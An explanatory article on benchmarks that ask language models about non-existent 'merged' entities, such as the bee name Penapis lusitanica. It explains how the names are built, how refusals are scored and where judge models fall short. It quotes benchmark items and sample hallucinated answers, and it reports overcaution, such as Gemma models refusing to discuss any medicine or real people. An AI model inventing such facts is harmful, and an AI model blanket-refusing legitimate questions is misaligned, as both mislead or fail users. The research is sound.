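# How language models answer questions about things that do not exist but whose names are made from real ones

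## What is a merged entity, and why ask a model about one?

Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can answer questions about something that does not exist as fluently as they answer other questions. Researchers measure this tendency by asking models about things that the researchers have made sure are not real. For example, *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives "I want to know more about animal Penapis lusitanica" as a sample prompt for its benchmark, a set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers.

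No animal is called *Penapis lusitanica*, but both halves of the name are in use. *Penapis* is a genus of bees. *Penapis Michener, 1965* (CRIA, 2008), an entry in an online bee catalogue, lists it from seven places, all in Chile. The genus is small, and *Penapis larraini Packer, a new species of rophitine bee* (Packer, 2012) described only its fourth species, from a fog oasis in the coastal desert. The genus is named after the Chilean entomologist Luis Peña, according to *Penapis larraini Packer, new species*, an online record of that description. *Lusitanica* means "of Lusitania", the Roman province that covered most of modern Portugal and part of western Spain. Dozens of species have some form of the word in their names, including *Chioglossa lusitanica*, the gold-striped salamander of north-western Iberia. Taken literally, the full name would belong to a Portuguese species in a Chilean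 bee genus. A bee specialist might notice the mismatch, but most people would see an ordinary Latin name, genus first and species second.

A merged entity is something that does not exist, with a name that someone made by recombining parts of real names. It can be an animal, such as *Penapis lusitanica*, or an event. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) recombined parts of the names of real accidents to make names such as "Delta Air train crash". When they asked Google's model Gemma 3 12B where this crash happened, it answered North Tarrytown, New York, and gave the crash a second name.

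Models do not all answer in this way. Bang and colleagues print sample answers about several other merged names. The answer about *Psychomyiella retortus* was that it appears to be a species of caddisfly, an insect related to moths and butterflies, whose larvae live in water and build cases out of silk, sand and bits of plant. Much of this is true of caddisflies, but *Psychomyiella retortus* does not exist. The answer about *Roncus basilice* was that the model could find no specific information, that the name might be a misspelling, and that more context would help.

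The caddisfly answer is a hallucination, which here means any specific information a model gives about an entity that does not exist. The other answer is a refusal, a statement that the entity is unfamiliar to the model or seems not to exist. Many papers call this "abstention".

### Where the answers come from

A language model acquires its knowledge in pre-training. Software adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, to make it better at predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of web pages, books and articles. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. If that text is a question about an animal, the model tends to produce what usually follows such a question in ordinary writing, which is seldom "I have never heard of it".

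Developers then tune the base model into a chat model by training it on examples of good answers and often on people's ratings of its own answers. Much of the refusing starts at this stage. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge*, compared base and chat versions of Llama 2, a family of models from Meta. They used both answerable questions and unanswerable ones, which rested on made-up things or false premises. The smallest base model refused both kinds at nearly the same rate, 7.4 percent of the unanswerable questions and 7.1 percent of the answerable ones. Its chat version refused 25.5 percent and 10.1 percent. Tuning had made the model refuse more often and more selectively, though it still answered about three quarters of the unanswerable questions.

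A model's knowledge boundary separates what it learned in training from what it did not. Bang and colleagues hold that a model should ideally recognise this boundary and decline to answer questions beyond it. Even a name that appeared in the training text can fall outside the boundary, because the model may have retained nothing about a name it was trained on only once or twice.

Chat models also decline questions on subjects their developers consider risky. These safety refusals can spoil a test of this kind. Bang and colleagues asked two of Google's Gemma 2 models about medicines that do not exist and found that the models would not discuss any medicine, real or invented. Both models therefore scored zero on the false acceptance rate, the share of questions about non-existent entities on which a model treats the entity as real. The same models accepted most of the non-existent animals.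 The zero came from a policy about medical advice, so it doesn't show whether the models could spot a made-up drug.

### Hallucination and factual error

Researchers have used the word "hallucination" for several things, and Bang and colleagues try to clarify it by specifying what an answer should be consistent with. An extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the model's training data and is neither supported nor refuted by the prompt. An intrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the prompt, including any document the user supplied. Factual errors, which are inconsistent with the real world, overlap with hallucinations but are not a type of hallucination in this scheme.

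Bang and colleagues use the Olympics as their running example. Suppose a user asks a model whose training data stop in September 2023 about the latest Summer Olympics. If it answers Tokyo, in 2021, it is wrong, because Paris held the Games in 2024. But the answer agrees with the training data, so Bang and colleagues count it as a factual error and not as a hallucination. If the model answers Cape Town, which has never hosted the Games, that is an extrinsic hallucination. If the user instead supplies a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars, and asks where they took place according to the document, the answer "Paris" is an intrinsic hallucination. It is true, but it contradicts the document.

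The other example is Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist and whose name a language model made up. The sample answer praises the shop's unique collections. This praise is an extrinsic hallucination because nothing in the training data could have supported it.

Two much-cited surveys, by Huang and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, draw the line differently and count conflicts with established fact as hallucinations too. Bang and colleagues object that the two problems need different solutions. Refusing to answer when unsure makes a model hallucinate less but does not add to its knowledge, whereas access to fresh documents lets it correct its outdated answer about the Olympics. This is a good reason to keep the two notions separate, but Bang and colleagues' definition is hard to apply because outsiders can rarely inspect a model's training data. They use Wikipedia as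 a stand-in, and when they checked 500 model claims by hand, they could neither confirm nor refute 5 percent of them from Wikipedia.

The disagreement over definitions mostly doesn't matter for a merged entity. *Penapis lusitanica* does not exist and, unless by accident, does not appear in the training data, so a description of its diet fails under either definition.

### Neighbouring cases

Storyhouse is a wholly invented entity, meaning that a person or a model made up its name without splicing real names together. The name suggests books, but it does not combine the names of two real bookstores. The parts of a merged entity's name are real, so a model may have facts about them to draw on, such as facts about *Penapis* and about several animals called *lusitanica*. Models accept the two kinds of name at different rates, so the results are worth keeping separate.

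Some real names look invented. *Nesomys narindaensis* is an extinct rodent from north-western Madagascar, which Bang and colleagues mention as a topic that probably appears far less often in training data than the Second World War or the band Maroon 5. To a model that has retained nothing about the rodent, its name may look much like *Penapis lusitanica*, another well-formed but unfamiliar Latin name. But questions about the rodent have true answers. The model can honestly say that it does not know the animal, but it would be mistaken if it said that there is no such animal.

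A question can also be faulty when every entity it names is real. *HalluLens* cites one from an older benchmark, FreshQA, which asks for the text of the tweet Donald Trump posted in 2022 after Elon Musk lifted the ban on his Twitter account. That tweet does not exist, although Trump, Musk and Twitter do. Liu and colleagues put such false premises in a separate part of their test and define them as non-existent relations between known entities. Like questions about merged entities, these questions contain a false presupposition, which is something a question takes for granted. For example, "Where did the Delta Air train crash happen?" takes for granted that the crash happened. The two kinds of question require different things of the model, however. It may have learned enough about Trump's account to correct the user, but it has learned nothing about *Penapis lusitanica* and has to recognize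 that it lacks this knowledge.

### Why ask questions that have no answer

The main attraction of asking about merged entities is that nobody has to write an answer key. Jung and Gonen state that any information about a non-existent concept is hallucination by definition. Long answers about real things are harder to check. In another part of *HalluLens*, Bang and colleagues split each of these answers into separate claims, searched Wikipedia for passages relevant to each claim, and had a language model decide whether the passages supported it. The verdicts matched those of human checkers 76.8 percent of the time. For non-existent things, they used a judge model, a language model that labels another model's answers, and it only had to decide whether the answer treated the thing as real. It agreed with people on 94.77 percent of a sample of 440 answers.

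Asking about non-existent things also lets researchers test a model despite the secrecy and size of its training data. If a model gives a wrong answer about a real but obscure rodent, an outsider cannot easily tell whether the facts were missing from the training data, were present but not retained, or were wrong in the source. Liu and colleagues chose made-up concepts because auditing the training data for gaps is impractical, but it is possible to write a question that the data are certain not to cover. Bang and colleagues add that training data differ between models, so only something that does not exist is sure to be unknown to all of them.

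That guarantee holds only for a time. In *HypoTermQA*, Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel (2024) illustrate their test by asking about a real language model called Platypus and an invented one called Wolf, and they note that no Wolf existed when they wrote. Publishing an invented name can also put it into training data. Any model trained after April 2025 may have been trained on *HalluLens*, which includes the name *Penapis lusitanica*. Bang and colleagues therefore generate new names for each round of testing, which is easy because there are practically unlimited ways to merge real names.

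Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel also claim that inventing facts about a non-existent term is a stronger sign of a tendency to hallucinate than mixing up two real things. This is reasonable for their own terms, which a model made up from common words, but less secure for merged entities. A model that describes a desert bee in reply to the *Penapis* question may be confusing the name with a similar real one rather than inventing facts. The user gets a false description either way, but the cause may be different.

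Few people will ever ask about a Portuguese *Penapis*, but Jung and Gonen argue that non-existent concepts can stand in for rare ones, which people do ask about, including in medicine and law. They compared refusals on three sets of concepts: non-existent ones, real ones with at most 15 occurrences in a corpus of more than 2.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and real ones with at least 500. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, refusal rates on non-existent concepts had a correlation of 0.755 with those on rare concepts and 0.322 with those on common concepts, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Some models refuse more often than others whatever the concept, which alone would produce some correlation, but it would not easily explain why the figure is so much higher for rare concepts. The result supports using made-up names to study how models respond to obscure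 ones. Refusal is still less welcome when the concept is real, because a person who asks about a rare disease is hoping for an answer.

Inventing details is the right response when a user wants fiction, such as a habitat for a made-up bee in a novel. Bang and colleagues make this point in a footnote. They also relied on it to collect names of historical events that never happened, by telling language models that they were writing fiction and needed ideas. The same sentence about a non-existent thing can therefore be helpful or a hallucination, depending on what the user asked for. The *Penapis* prompt is a plain request for information, with no suggestion of fiction.

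### Earlier tests

Jung and Gonen list *HalluLens* and three older tests as forerunners of their work. ALCUNA, which Yin, Huang and Wan published in 2023, tested models on artificially constructed concepts. Liu and colleagues followed in November 2023 with UnknownBench. One part of it has 2,078 questions about made-up things such as animals, foods, medicines and countries, and 2,072 about real ones, so that a model cannot do well just by refusing everything. HypoTermQA, released in February 2024, has 19,508 questions, many of which pair a made-up term with a real one from the same field, which makes the made-up term harder to spot.

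Jung and Gonen object that most of this earlier work covers few subjects or relies on language models to invent the names, and that either limits how far a test can grow. Their own benchmark has more than 60,000 non-existent concepts, all derived from real names and terms.

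## How are the names made, and how do testers know that nothing bears them?

A short program can make thousands of merged names. Showing that nothing has those names is harder, because no list or collection of text covers everything that exists. Bang and colleagues look up each merged name in the list that supplied its parts. Jung and Gonen search for theirs in a 2.3-trillion-token corpus.

### Swapping words between real names

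In *HalluLens*, Bang and colleagues call the merged-name part MixedEntities. The names of animals, plants and bacteria come from the Integrated Taxonomic Information System (ITIS), a public database of scientific names. Medicine names come from a list of 250,000 products. A program swaps words between names on the same list and discards any result already on that list. It repeats this until it has 2,000 names in each of the four domains, 8,000 in all. Bang and colleagues regard this check as enough and do not search the web for these names.

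Suppose the program starts from *Penapis penai*, a real Chilean bee listed in the Catalogue of Bees in the Neotropical Region (*Penapis penai Michener, 1965*, 2008). It replaces *penai* with the second word of another animal's name. If that word is *lusitanica*, from the gold-striped salamander, the lookup finds no match for *Penapis lusitanica* and the program keeps the name. If the word is *toroi*, the program should discard the result, because *Penapis toroi* is another real bee.

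The program then inserts the name into one of ten templates, such as "Can you describe the animal known as ...?". Every template specifies what kind of thing the name is supposed to refer to, so it is clear whether *Penapis lusitanica* is meant to be an animal or a plant.

The swapped words keep their original endings, which can produce ungrammatical Latin. When a species name is an adjective, its ending should match the gender of the genus. *Cheumatopsyche cingulatus*, a sample name in *HalluLens*, combines a feminine genus with a masculine adjective, where a taxonomist would have written *cingulata*. Few users would notice the error, but a model trained on a lot of biological text might detect it.

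The same method gives medicines such as "Kiwiflam Berry Transpules" and "Dalevo-M Granules".

### Asking language models for names

*HalluLens* also has a part, GeneratedEntities, that uses wholly invented entities. Bang and colleagues ask language models to brainstorm names for six types of business, six types of event and 25 types of product. For a business name, for example, they pose as someone opening a new restaurant or bar in a particular city, ask for a name that does not already exist there, and add, "I want it to sound familiar."

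Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Mistral Nemo generate the names. Two of them propose names and the third combines the proposals. Bang and colleagues rotated the models because a test with names from a single model favoured some models over others. Mistral Nemo, for instance, was least likely to accept names it had made up itself. But Llama's names were harder than the others' for both GPT-4o and Llama itself, so models do not always do better on their own names. When Bang and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Claude 3 Sonnet as a generator, the ranking of the three models they compared stayed the same.

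No source list exists for names of this kind, so Bang and colleagues search for each one with the Brave search engine and keep only those that do not appear. They make three sets, each with 300 businesses, 300 events and 50 product brands, or 1,950 names in total.

### Blending words and joining phrases

For *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen started with 17 sets of real names and terms. Five contain technical terms from medicine, science and law, eleven contain names of events such as festivals, elections and accidents, and one contains names of creative works and places. To protect privacy, they left out names that probably belonged to people.

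To invent a technical term, a program first makes a new word by cutting two real words at a common prefix or suffix and joining the front of one to the back of the other. For example, it removes *-ic* from *enteric* and *macro-* from *macromolecule* to make *entermolecule*. The program then takes a real term of up to four words and replaces either the first or last half with the new word, so "nuclear chemistry" becomes "entermolecule chemistry".

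The replacement can also be an ordinary word from another term, which gives names such as "hemophilia lymphoma". A search is then essential, because the program could produce the name of something real. Replacing "nuclear" with "organic" in "nuclear chemistry", for example, would give "organic chemistry".

Event names often consist of a stock phrase and a distinctive part, so Jung and Gonen use a different method for them. The program counts how often each sequence of two or three words occurs in a category. Among historical events, "Battle for" is frequent, so the program treats it as a stock phrase, and it treats the rarer "Wagner" as a distinctive part. Because "Battle for" ends in a preposition, the program puts the distinctive part after it and gets "Battle for Wagner". With "Moscow" it would get "Battle for Moscow", but the search should remove that name because it is commonly used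 for the fighting outside the city in 1941. Some of the names in the benchmark are clumsy, such as "Hama Battle of Fort" and "Conference on Technology Asia-Pacific Digital".

Jung and Gonen search for each name in Dolma v1.7, a collection of web pages, academic papers, code, books and encyclopedias. They look for exact matches to four versions of the name: as generated, in all capitals, in lower case and with every word capitalized. If any version appears even once, they discard the name.

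After this filter, 62,411 names remain, made up of 36,901 terms and 25,510 entities. The entity count comes from Jung and Gonen's table. The paper's text gives 25,890, which is probably a mistake because it doesn't match the total. Nearly half of the names, 28,347, come from a single set of medical terms, but Jung and Gonen's overall averages give each of the 17 sets equal weight.

### What the checks can miss

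A lookup will miss a real thing that is not on the list. Insecta.pro's *Genus Penapis*, a page on an entomology website, lists three species but not *Penapis larraini*, the bee from the fog oasis. Moure (2022) includes it in *Penapis larraini Packer, 2012*. A program that relied on the shorter list would wrongly conclude that nothing is named *Penapis larraini*.

ITIS is much larger but has gaps too. According to Catalogue of Life's *Database Details* (2019), it aims to cover all living things of interest to North America and treats some groups only for the New World, so an Old World species in one of those groups could be missing. Its contents also change, and its home page has reported 3,703 new and edited names in a single update. Bang and colleagues give its size as over 145,000 records, while the Biodiversity Heritage Library gives over 868,000 scientific names. The two figures may count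 different things, but if Bang and colleagues used a partial copy, their lookup would have missed more real names.

Taxonomists also make names in much the same way as the program. When they move a species to another genus, its name usually keeps the second word and gets a new first word. One species can therefore have several names in the literature, and a merged name could match an old one that is missing from the list.

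For animals, though, the risk of mistaking a real name for an invented one is small. The genus *Penapis* had four known species in 2012. If a program combined the genus name with 10,000 different second words, only about four of the results would be real. If the list used to check them lacked one of those species, one name in 10,000 would wrongly pass as invented.

Medicines are riskier, because one brand often comes in several forms. A program that combines a tablet's brand with the word "Cream" from another product may name a cream that pharmacies already sell. *HalluLens* may contain such a case. Its instructions to the judge model for non-existent medicines include a sample answer that describes "Acivir Cream" as an antiviral for skin infections caused by the herpes simplex virus. The sample verdict is that the answer treats the medicine as real.

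Acivir Cream is a real medicine, and the sample answer is broadly right. Alagh's *Acivir Cream*, a page on an online pharmacy, describes it as a treatment for cold sores and genital herpes. TGA's *ACIVIR 5% CREAM aciclovir 5% w/w tube (2024-25)*, an entry from Australia's medicines regulator, puts the strength in the middle of the name, so an exact search for "Acivir Cream" would not find it. Bang and colleagues may have chosen a real medicine on purpose, to give the judge an example of acceptance. But if their recipe produced the name, the benchmark would count a correct answer as a hallucination. Such mistakes would most penalize well-informed models, since they are the ones able to describe the medicine correctly.

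A search of Dolma covers far more than any list, but Jung and Gonen acknowledge that it can still miss things that exist. The text in Dolma stops in 2023, so the search would miss a festival founded in 2025, even though newer models may have learned about it. Some of the made-up events also have years in their names, which the program generates at random between 1000 and 2299. Some of these events, such as an election in 2031, could still happen, and a model could reject others, such as a film festival in 1374, from the date alone.

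Exact matching can also miss places where a name appears. A newspaper would probably write "the battle for Wagner" in the middle of a sentence, with a small "b" and a capital "W", and none of the four versions matches that. A search for "hemophilia lymphoma" would miss the British spelling "haemophilia". Wrongly discarding a name because its words happen to occur together somewhere does little harm, since the program can always make another.

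A more basic difficulty is that a name nobody has written down may still describe something. "Levamisole dermatitis" is in *PHANTOMBENCH* because the search did not find it. But levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so a doctor could reasonably use the phrase for a rash caused by the drug. An answer that explains the phrase this way derives a sensible meaning from its parts, which is hard to call a hallucination. If the answer also gives a discoverer and a date, those details are made up. The problem is greatest for terms made entirely of real words. "Entermolecule chemistry" has no such obvious reading, and neither does *Penapis lusitanica*, because a species name does not define the species.

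Jung and Gonen's search of Dolma v1.7 provides stronger evidence for OLMo-7B than for the other models they tested, because OLMo-7B's developers pre-trained it on that dataset. If the search found none of the four versions of a name, those versions were absent from the model's pre-training text. For the other models, Dolma only stands in for training data that the researchers did not search.

### Do the names look real?

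If a name looks strange, a model might reject it on sight, which would make the test too easy. For example, *Pseudobacterium imaginarius*, the sample name in the Helmholtz Centre for Infection Research's *Hallucination Detection Process*, contains the Latin word for "imaginary". Bang and colleagues report no human ratings of their names, but Jung and Gonen had two fluent English speakers rate a sample of theirs from 1 to 5 for plausibility and specificity. A name was plausible if it looked realistic and well formed, and specific if it picked out something in particular, unlike a general phrase such as "purple vegetable". The raters also scored some rare real names for comparison.

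| Kind of name | Quality | Mean for made-up names | Mean for rare real names | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terms | Plausibility | 3.89 | 3.50 | 0.13 |
| Terms | Specificity | 3.06 | 3.25 | 0.77 |
| Entities | Plausibility | 3.71 | 4.29 | 0.08 |
| Entities | Specificity | 2.64 | 3.62 | 0.02 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two groups were alike, and researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant. Only the difference in the specificity of entities is significant. The made-up entities scored almost a point lower, and Jung and Gonen acknowledge that their method does not yet capture how specific real names are.

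The paper somewhat overstates the plausibility of the made-up entities by calling it comparable to that of real ones. The made-up names scored 0.58 points lower, and the comparison included only 12 real entities and 10 real terms, too few to detect a moderate difference reliably. The two raters also barely agreed on the plausibility of terms, with an agreement score of 0.056 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The ratings show that the names are not obvious nonsense, but they do not establish that people find them as convincing as real ones.

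Vague names could skew the results in either direction. A model may respond to one with a clarifying question, which would make it look cautious. It may also explain the phrase as ordinary English, which a judge could mistake for belief that a particular thing has that name.

### New names for every test

Once a benchmark is public, its names can end up in training data. A model might then learn to refuse only *Penapis lusitanica* while still accepting other merged names, and its score would overstate its caution. If people posted other models' descriptions of the animal and a new model learned those as facts, its score could instead understate its caution.

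Making new names for each test avoids both problems, because two tests will rarely share a name. Suppose a list has 10,000 genus names and 10,000 species names. They form 100 million pairs, and only a tiny fraction of these belong to real species. If two testers each draw 2,000 pairs at random, the expected number of shared names is 2,000 × 2,000 ÷ 100,000,000, or 0.04. So a model that had memorised every name in one test would gain almost nothing in the next.

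The lookup in the source list is also quick to repeat. Searching Dolma takes a lot of storage, so Jung and Gonen suggest that researchers with fewer resources use another large corpus, or a web search if they need only a few names. A web search can also find things named since 2023, and it would tend to rule out names from earlier benchmarks, since those are now on the web.

Changing the questions makes results harder to reproduce, since a model may score higher just because it received easier names. Bang and colleagues ran three trials with each model to check for this. The scores varied little and the rankings stayed consistent, so chance differences in the names do not seem to explain the large differences between models.

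Testing with new names does not stop a developer from training a model on names made the same way. Bang and colleagues have published their code, so anyone can use it to make thousands of merged names and train a model to refuse them. The model would then do well on names it had never encountered, perhaps because it had learned to spot mismatched Latin endings or unlikely pairs of words. Testers could not tell from a high score whether it had also become better at recognising what it does not know.

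## When does an answer count as a refusal, and is refusing always right?

Researchers score a model on merged entities by labeling each answer good or bad and counting how often the bad label comes up. Bang and colleagues check whether the answer treats the entity as real, while Jung and Gonen check whether the model refused. The two tests usually agree, but some answers are neither a clear refusal nor a clear mistake. A model can also do well on both tests by refusing almost everything, so its score means little unless it is also tested on questions about real things.

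### The three rates

- False acceptance rate = answers that treat the entity as real ÷ all answers about non-existent entities
- Hallucination rate = answers that are not refusals ÷ all answers about non-existent entities
- False refusal rate = refusals of answerable questions ÷ all answerable questions

Lower is better for all three measures. Bang and colleagues use the false acceptance rate. Jung and Gonen use the hallucination rate, which is the share of answers that are not refusals. They write it as HR = (1/N) Σ 1[Abstain(rᵢ) = False], where N is the number of questions and rᵢ is the answer to question i. The term after the Σ is 1 if that answer is not a refusal and 0 if it is.

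One sentence in the April 2025 preprint of *HalluLens* mistakenly defines the false acceptance rate as the share of cases in which the model does not believe that the entity exists. By that definition, a model that refused everything would score 100 percent. The rest of the preprint uses the opposite meaning, and Bang and colleagues corrected the sentence in the version they published in July 2025. *HalluLens* also uses "hallucination rate" in a second sense in its part about real facts, where it means the share of attempted questions that the model answered wrongly.

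The table below applies the rules to seven answers, five about non-existent things and two about real people. The answer about entermolecule chemistry is invented, and the others come from *HalluLens*.

| Subject | Answer in brief | Treats it as real? | Refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Psychomyiella retortus* | It appears to be a species of caddisfly. | Yes | No |
| *Koponeniella brandegeei* | It is a flowering plant from Mexico, and the model can confidently add nothing more. | Yes | No |
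| *Roncus basilice* | The model found no information, and the name may be a misspelling. | No | Yes |
| *Pseudopagurodes crinita* | The model found no information, but *Pseudopagurodes* is a genus of hermit crabs. | No | Yes |
| Entermolecule chemistry | It has no single place of discovery. | Yes | Yes |
| Virginia Lee Gregg (real) | The model found no information on a person of that name. | – | Yes |
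| Anna van der Breggen (real) | The user is wrong about her joining a cycling team in 2014. | – | No |

Three of the five answers about non-existent things treat them as real, so the false acceptance rate is 60 percent. Only two of the five are not refusals, so the hallucination rate is 40 percent. One of the two answers about real people is a refusal, so the false refusal rate is 50 percent.

The entermolecule answer accounts for the gap between 60 and 40 percent. Suppose a user asks where entermolecule chemistry was discovered, and the model names no place but treats the field as real. Jung and Gonen list this behaviour as a kind of refusal, but their judge model could classify it differently, because it is instructed to reject answers that describe the term as if it were real. In *HalluLens*, the same answer should count as a false acceptance.

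The van der Breggen answer is not a refusal because Bang and colleagues tell their judge that correcting the user does not count as one. All the questions in that part of the benchmark are valid, so a correction there is a wrong answer. A model that wrongly denies that something real exists may therefore raise its count of wrong answers and not its false refusal rate. When a question is about a merged entity, however, correcting the user is the best thing a model can do.

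"Refusal" is also an odd word for some correct answers in *PHANTOMBENCH*. Jung and Gonen sometimes ask directly whether a made-up term exists, and they count "No" as a refusal even though it is a complete and correct answer.

Hallucination rates can also have different denominators. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and some reach the length limit before they finish. Jung and Gonen leave unfinished answers out of the hallucination rate. When they asked OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B where made-up terms came from, it finished 99.8 percent of its answers on the low reasoning setting and had a hallucination rate of 72.7 percent. On the medium setting, the rate fell to 43.9 percent, but the model finished only 24.5 percent of its answers. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from which questions it finished.

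### Hedged answers

Many answers combine a description with a warning. *TRAPSBench* (2026), which tests models on physics questions about videos, counts a hedged response as an answer if the model still commits to one. Jung and Gonen are more lenient and allow an answer to count as a refusal if it expresses enough uncertainty, leaving the judge to decide how much is enough.

Bang and colleagues give their judge labelled examples. In one, the answer is that *Psychomyiella retortus* "appears to be" a caddisfly, and the label is acceptance. In another, the answer is that Dalevo-M Granules "seems to be" a medication but is not widely recognised and may be a regional brand, and the label is non-acceptance. The labels may differ because the caddisfly answer goes on to describe the animal, whereas the other gives no details of what the medicine does.

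The Trixide-H Tablet example doesn't fit that pattern. The model offers some general information about the tablet and recommends consulting a doctor or pharmacist. The answer as printed contains no fact about the tablet but is labeled an acceptance, so an answer can raise the false acceptance rate without containing a hallucination.

The *Koponeniella brandegeei* answer should count as an acceptance under any of these rules. It describes a flowering plant native to Mexico and ends with "That's about all the factual information I can confidently provide". That sentence limits how much the model adds, but it presents the description as factual and doesn't cast doubt on it.

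Bang and colleagues quote it to show that Anthropic's Claude 3 models often express more uncertainty, even when they accept a name. The false acceptance rate doesn't reflect this uncertainty, because a short answer with one invented fact counts as much as a page about habitat and diet. The rate also doesn't measure how wrong an answer is. Another labelled example calls *Cheumatopsyche cingulatus* an earthworm, although *Cheumatopsyche* is a genus of caddisflies. That answer counts the same as the one about *Psychomyiella retortus*, which puts the invented species in the right group of insects.

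### Five kinds of refusal

Jung and Gonen divide refusals into five kinds and have a judge model choose the one that best describes each answer:

- Uncertainty: the model does not know the thing or cannot confirm that it exists.
- Alternative: the model assumes that the name is a mistake and describes something with a similar name.
- Context: the model asks for more information.
- Decompose: the model breaks the name into parts and guesses what it could mean.
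- Presume: the model does not answer the specific question but takes for granted that the thing exists.

Users learn nothing false from an "uncertainty" or "context" answer. When the name is made up, a "presume" answer is the hardest to defend as a refusal because it leaves the user's false belief in place. Whether a "decompose" answer is defensible depends on how the model presents its guess. The guess can be a sensible reading of an unfamiliar phrase, but a user may mistake it for a definition.

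Suggesting an alternative is often the most helpful response, because people misspell names. Someone who asked about *Pseudopagurodes crinita* may well have meant a real hermit crab. But the suggestion is only useful if it is true, which the hallucination rate does not measure.

Jung and Gonen inspected 64 refusals by hand, from several models and types of question, to find out how often refusals contain false information. They found that 23 contained specific factual claims about related things. After checking these claims on the web, they concluded that 11 of the 64 refusals (17.2 percent) contained information that was incorrect or about something non-existent.

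When they asked about the "Delta Air train crash", for example, Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B began well by replying that there did not appear to be a well-documented event of that name. It then offered a related incident from 2017, in which a train derailment near the Atlanta airport supposedly grounded a Delta plane briefly. A user who accepted the correction could still believe that the derailment happened.

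The sample is small. If it was random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 28 percent, and it may vary between models. Even 10 percent would matter. Suppose a model hallucinates on 20 of every 100 questions and refuses the other 80. If 17.2 percent of those refusals contain false information, about 14 of them would also mislead the user in some way, bringing the total to 34.

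### How well do the judge models apply the rules?

Bang and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B as their judge. It agreed with people on 417 of 440 answers from 11 models, or 94.77 percent. Errors on about 5 percent of answers cannot explain why one model accepts 11 percent of merged entities and another accepts 95 percent, but they could easily reverse the order of two models one percentage point apart.

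The errors may also affect some models more than others. Bang and colleagues note that models phrase their refusals differently, and they suggest checking the refusal style of any model their paper does not cover. Their judge, Llama 3.1 70B, was also one of the models they tested, so it judged its own answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the judge in *PHANTOMBENCH*, also judged its own answers. Both papers report only the judge's overall agreement with people, which would not reveal whether it favours its own answers.

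An agreement percentage is also hard to interpret without knowing how often people agree with each other. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, therefore propose comparing the judge with individual people. Jung and Gonen applied this test to 120 answers labelled by four graduate students, including one of the paper's authors.

The test sets aside one student at a time and compares that student's labels and the judge's with those of the other three. Suppose two of the three label an answer a refusal. If the judge does too but the student who was set aside does not, the judge agrees with two of them and the student with only one, so the judge gets the point. When the judge and the student agree with the others equally well, both get a point.

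The judge's advantage probability is its share of the possible points. A statistical test checks whether this share exceeds the student's share minus a margin, which allows for the judge being cheaper than a person. Jung and Gonen set the margin at 0.15. The winning rate is the proportion of students the judge beats in this way, and a judge passes if it beats at least half.

Gemini 2.5 Flash beat all four students, for a winning rate of 1.00. The margin lets a judge reach that rate while being noticeably worse than the students, but it made little difference here. Gemini's average advantage probability was 0.98, so the student did better than it on only about 2 percent of answers.

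This is good evidence that the judge labels answers much as the students do, but it doesn't show that their labels are correct. If the students accepted "presume" answers as refusals, for example, a judge that did the same would still agree with them. Many of the 120 answers were probably also easy to label, and a high score on those is little evidence that the judge would agree with the students on hedged ones.

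### The zero for medicines

Bang and colleagues gave the two Gemma 2 models a zero for refusing to discuss medicines. They entered it by hand after reading a sample of the answers, rather than taking it from the judge. The zero is defensible as a description of the answers, since the models gave no false information. But it also counts towards the average over the four domains of merged names, where it makes the models look better at recognising non-existent things than they were.

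| Model | False acceptance, all four domains | Without medicines |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.7% | 78.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 61.0% | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 80.6% |

Across all four domains, Gemma 2 9B appears to be about seven points better than GPT-4o. On animals, plants and bacteria alone, it is only about two points better, and Gemma 2 27B goes from better than GPT-4o to slightly worse.

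Results from *PHANTOMBENCH* also suggest that Gemma 2 is not especially good at spotting invented medical names. When Jung and Gonen asked Gemma 2 9B what made-up medical terms meant, its hallucination rate was 30 percent for the largest set of terms and 47 percent for a set based on the names of diseases. The model evidently answered questions about some medical subjects, and when it did, it often treated invented terms as real.

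Newer models can have similar policies. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 4 refused between 52 and 64 percent of questions about real athletes, writers and musicians. A test that used only invented people would give this model credit for refusing, even though its refusals have little to do with whether the person exists. Asking the same questions about real people, or real medicines, would reveal the problem.

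### Why the score needs a partner

A program that replied "I don't know" to everything would have a false acceptance rate of zero, the best possible score. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, comes close to this. It accepted only 19.8 percent of merged entities, the second-best result among the 13 models that Bang and colleagues tested. But it also refused 83.1 percent of the answerable questions they generated from Wikipedia pages, such as who played flute on "Living in the Material World". It answered only 8.7 percent of these questions correctly.

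In the July 2025 version of their paper, Bang and colleagues observe that models that refuse fewer answerable questions tend to accept more merged entities. Mistral Nemo, for example, refused only 1.1 percent of answerable questions and accepted 90.9 percent of merged entities. But some models do better than others on both measures, so a model's general level of caution explains only part of its score on merged entities. Llama 3.1 405B accepted 11.5 percent of merged entities and refused 56.8 percent of answerable questions, both lower rates than the 8B model's. Claude 3 Haiku did badly on both, accepting 69.1 percent and refusing 63.6 percent.

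A "false" refusal may still be honest. Bang and colleagues call the Wikipedia questions answerable because they assume the models were trained on Wikipedia, but a small model will not have retained everything in it. Qwen 2.5 7B, about the same size as Llama 3.1 8B, refused only 13.9 percent of the questions, answering 12.7 percent correctly and about 73 percent incorrectly. Llama answered 8.7 percent correctly and about 8 percent incorrectly. If the two models know roughly the same amount, most of Llama's refusals replaced wrong answers rather than right ones.

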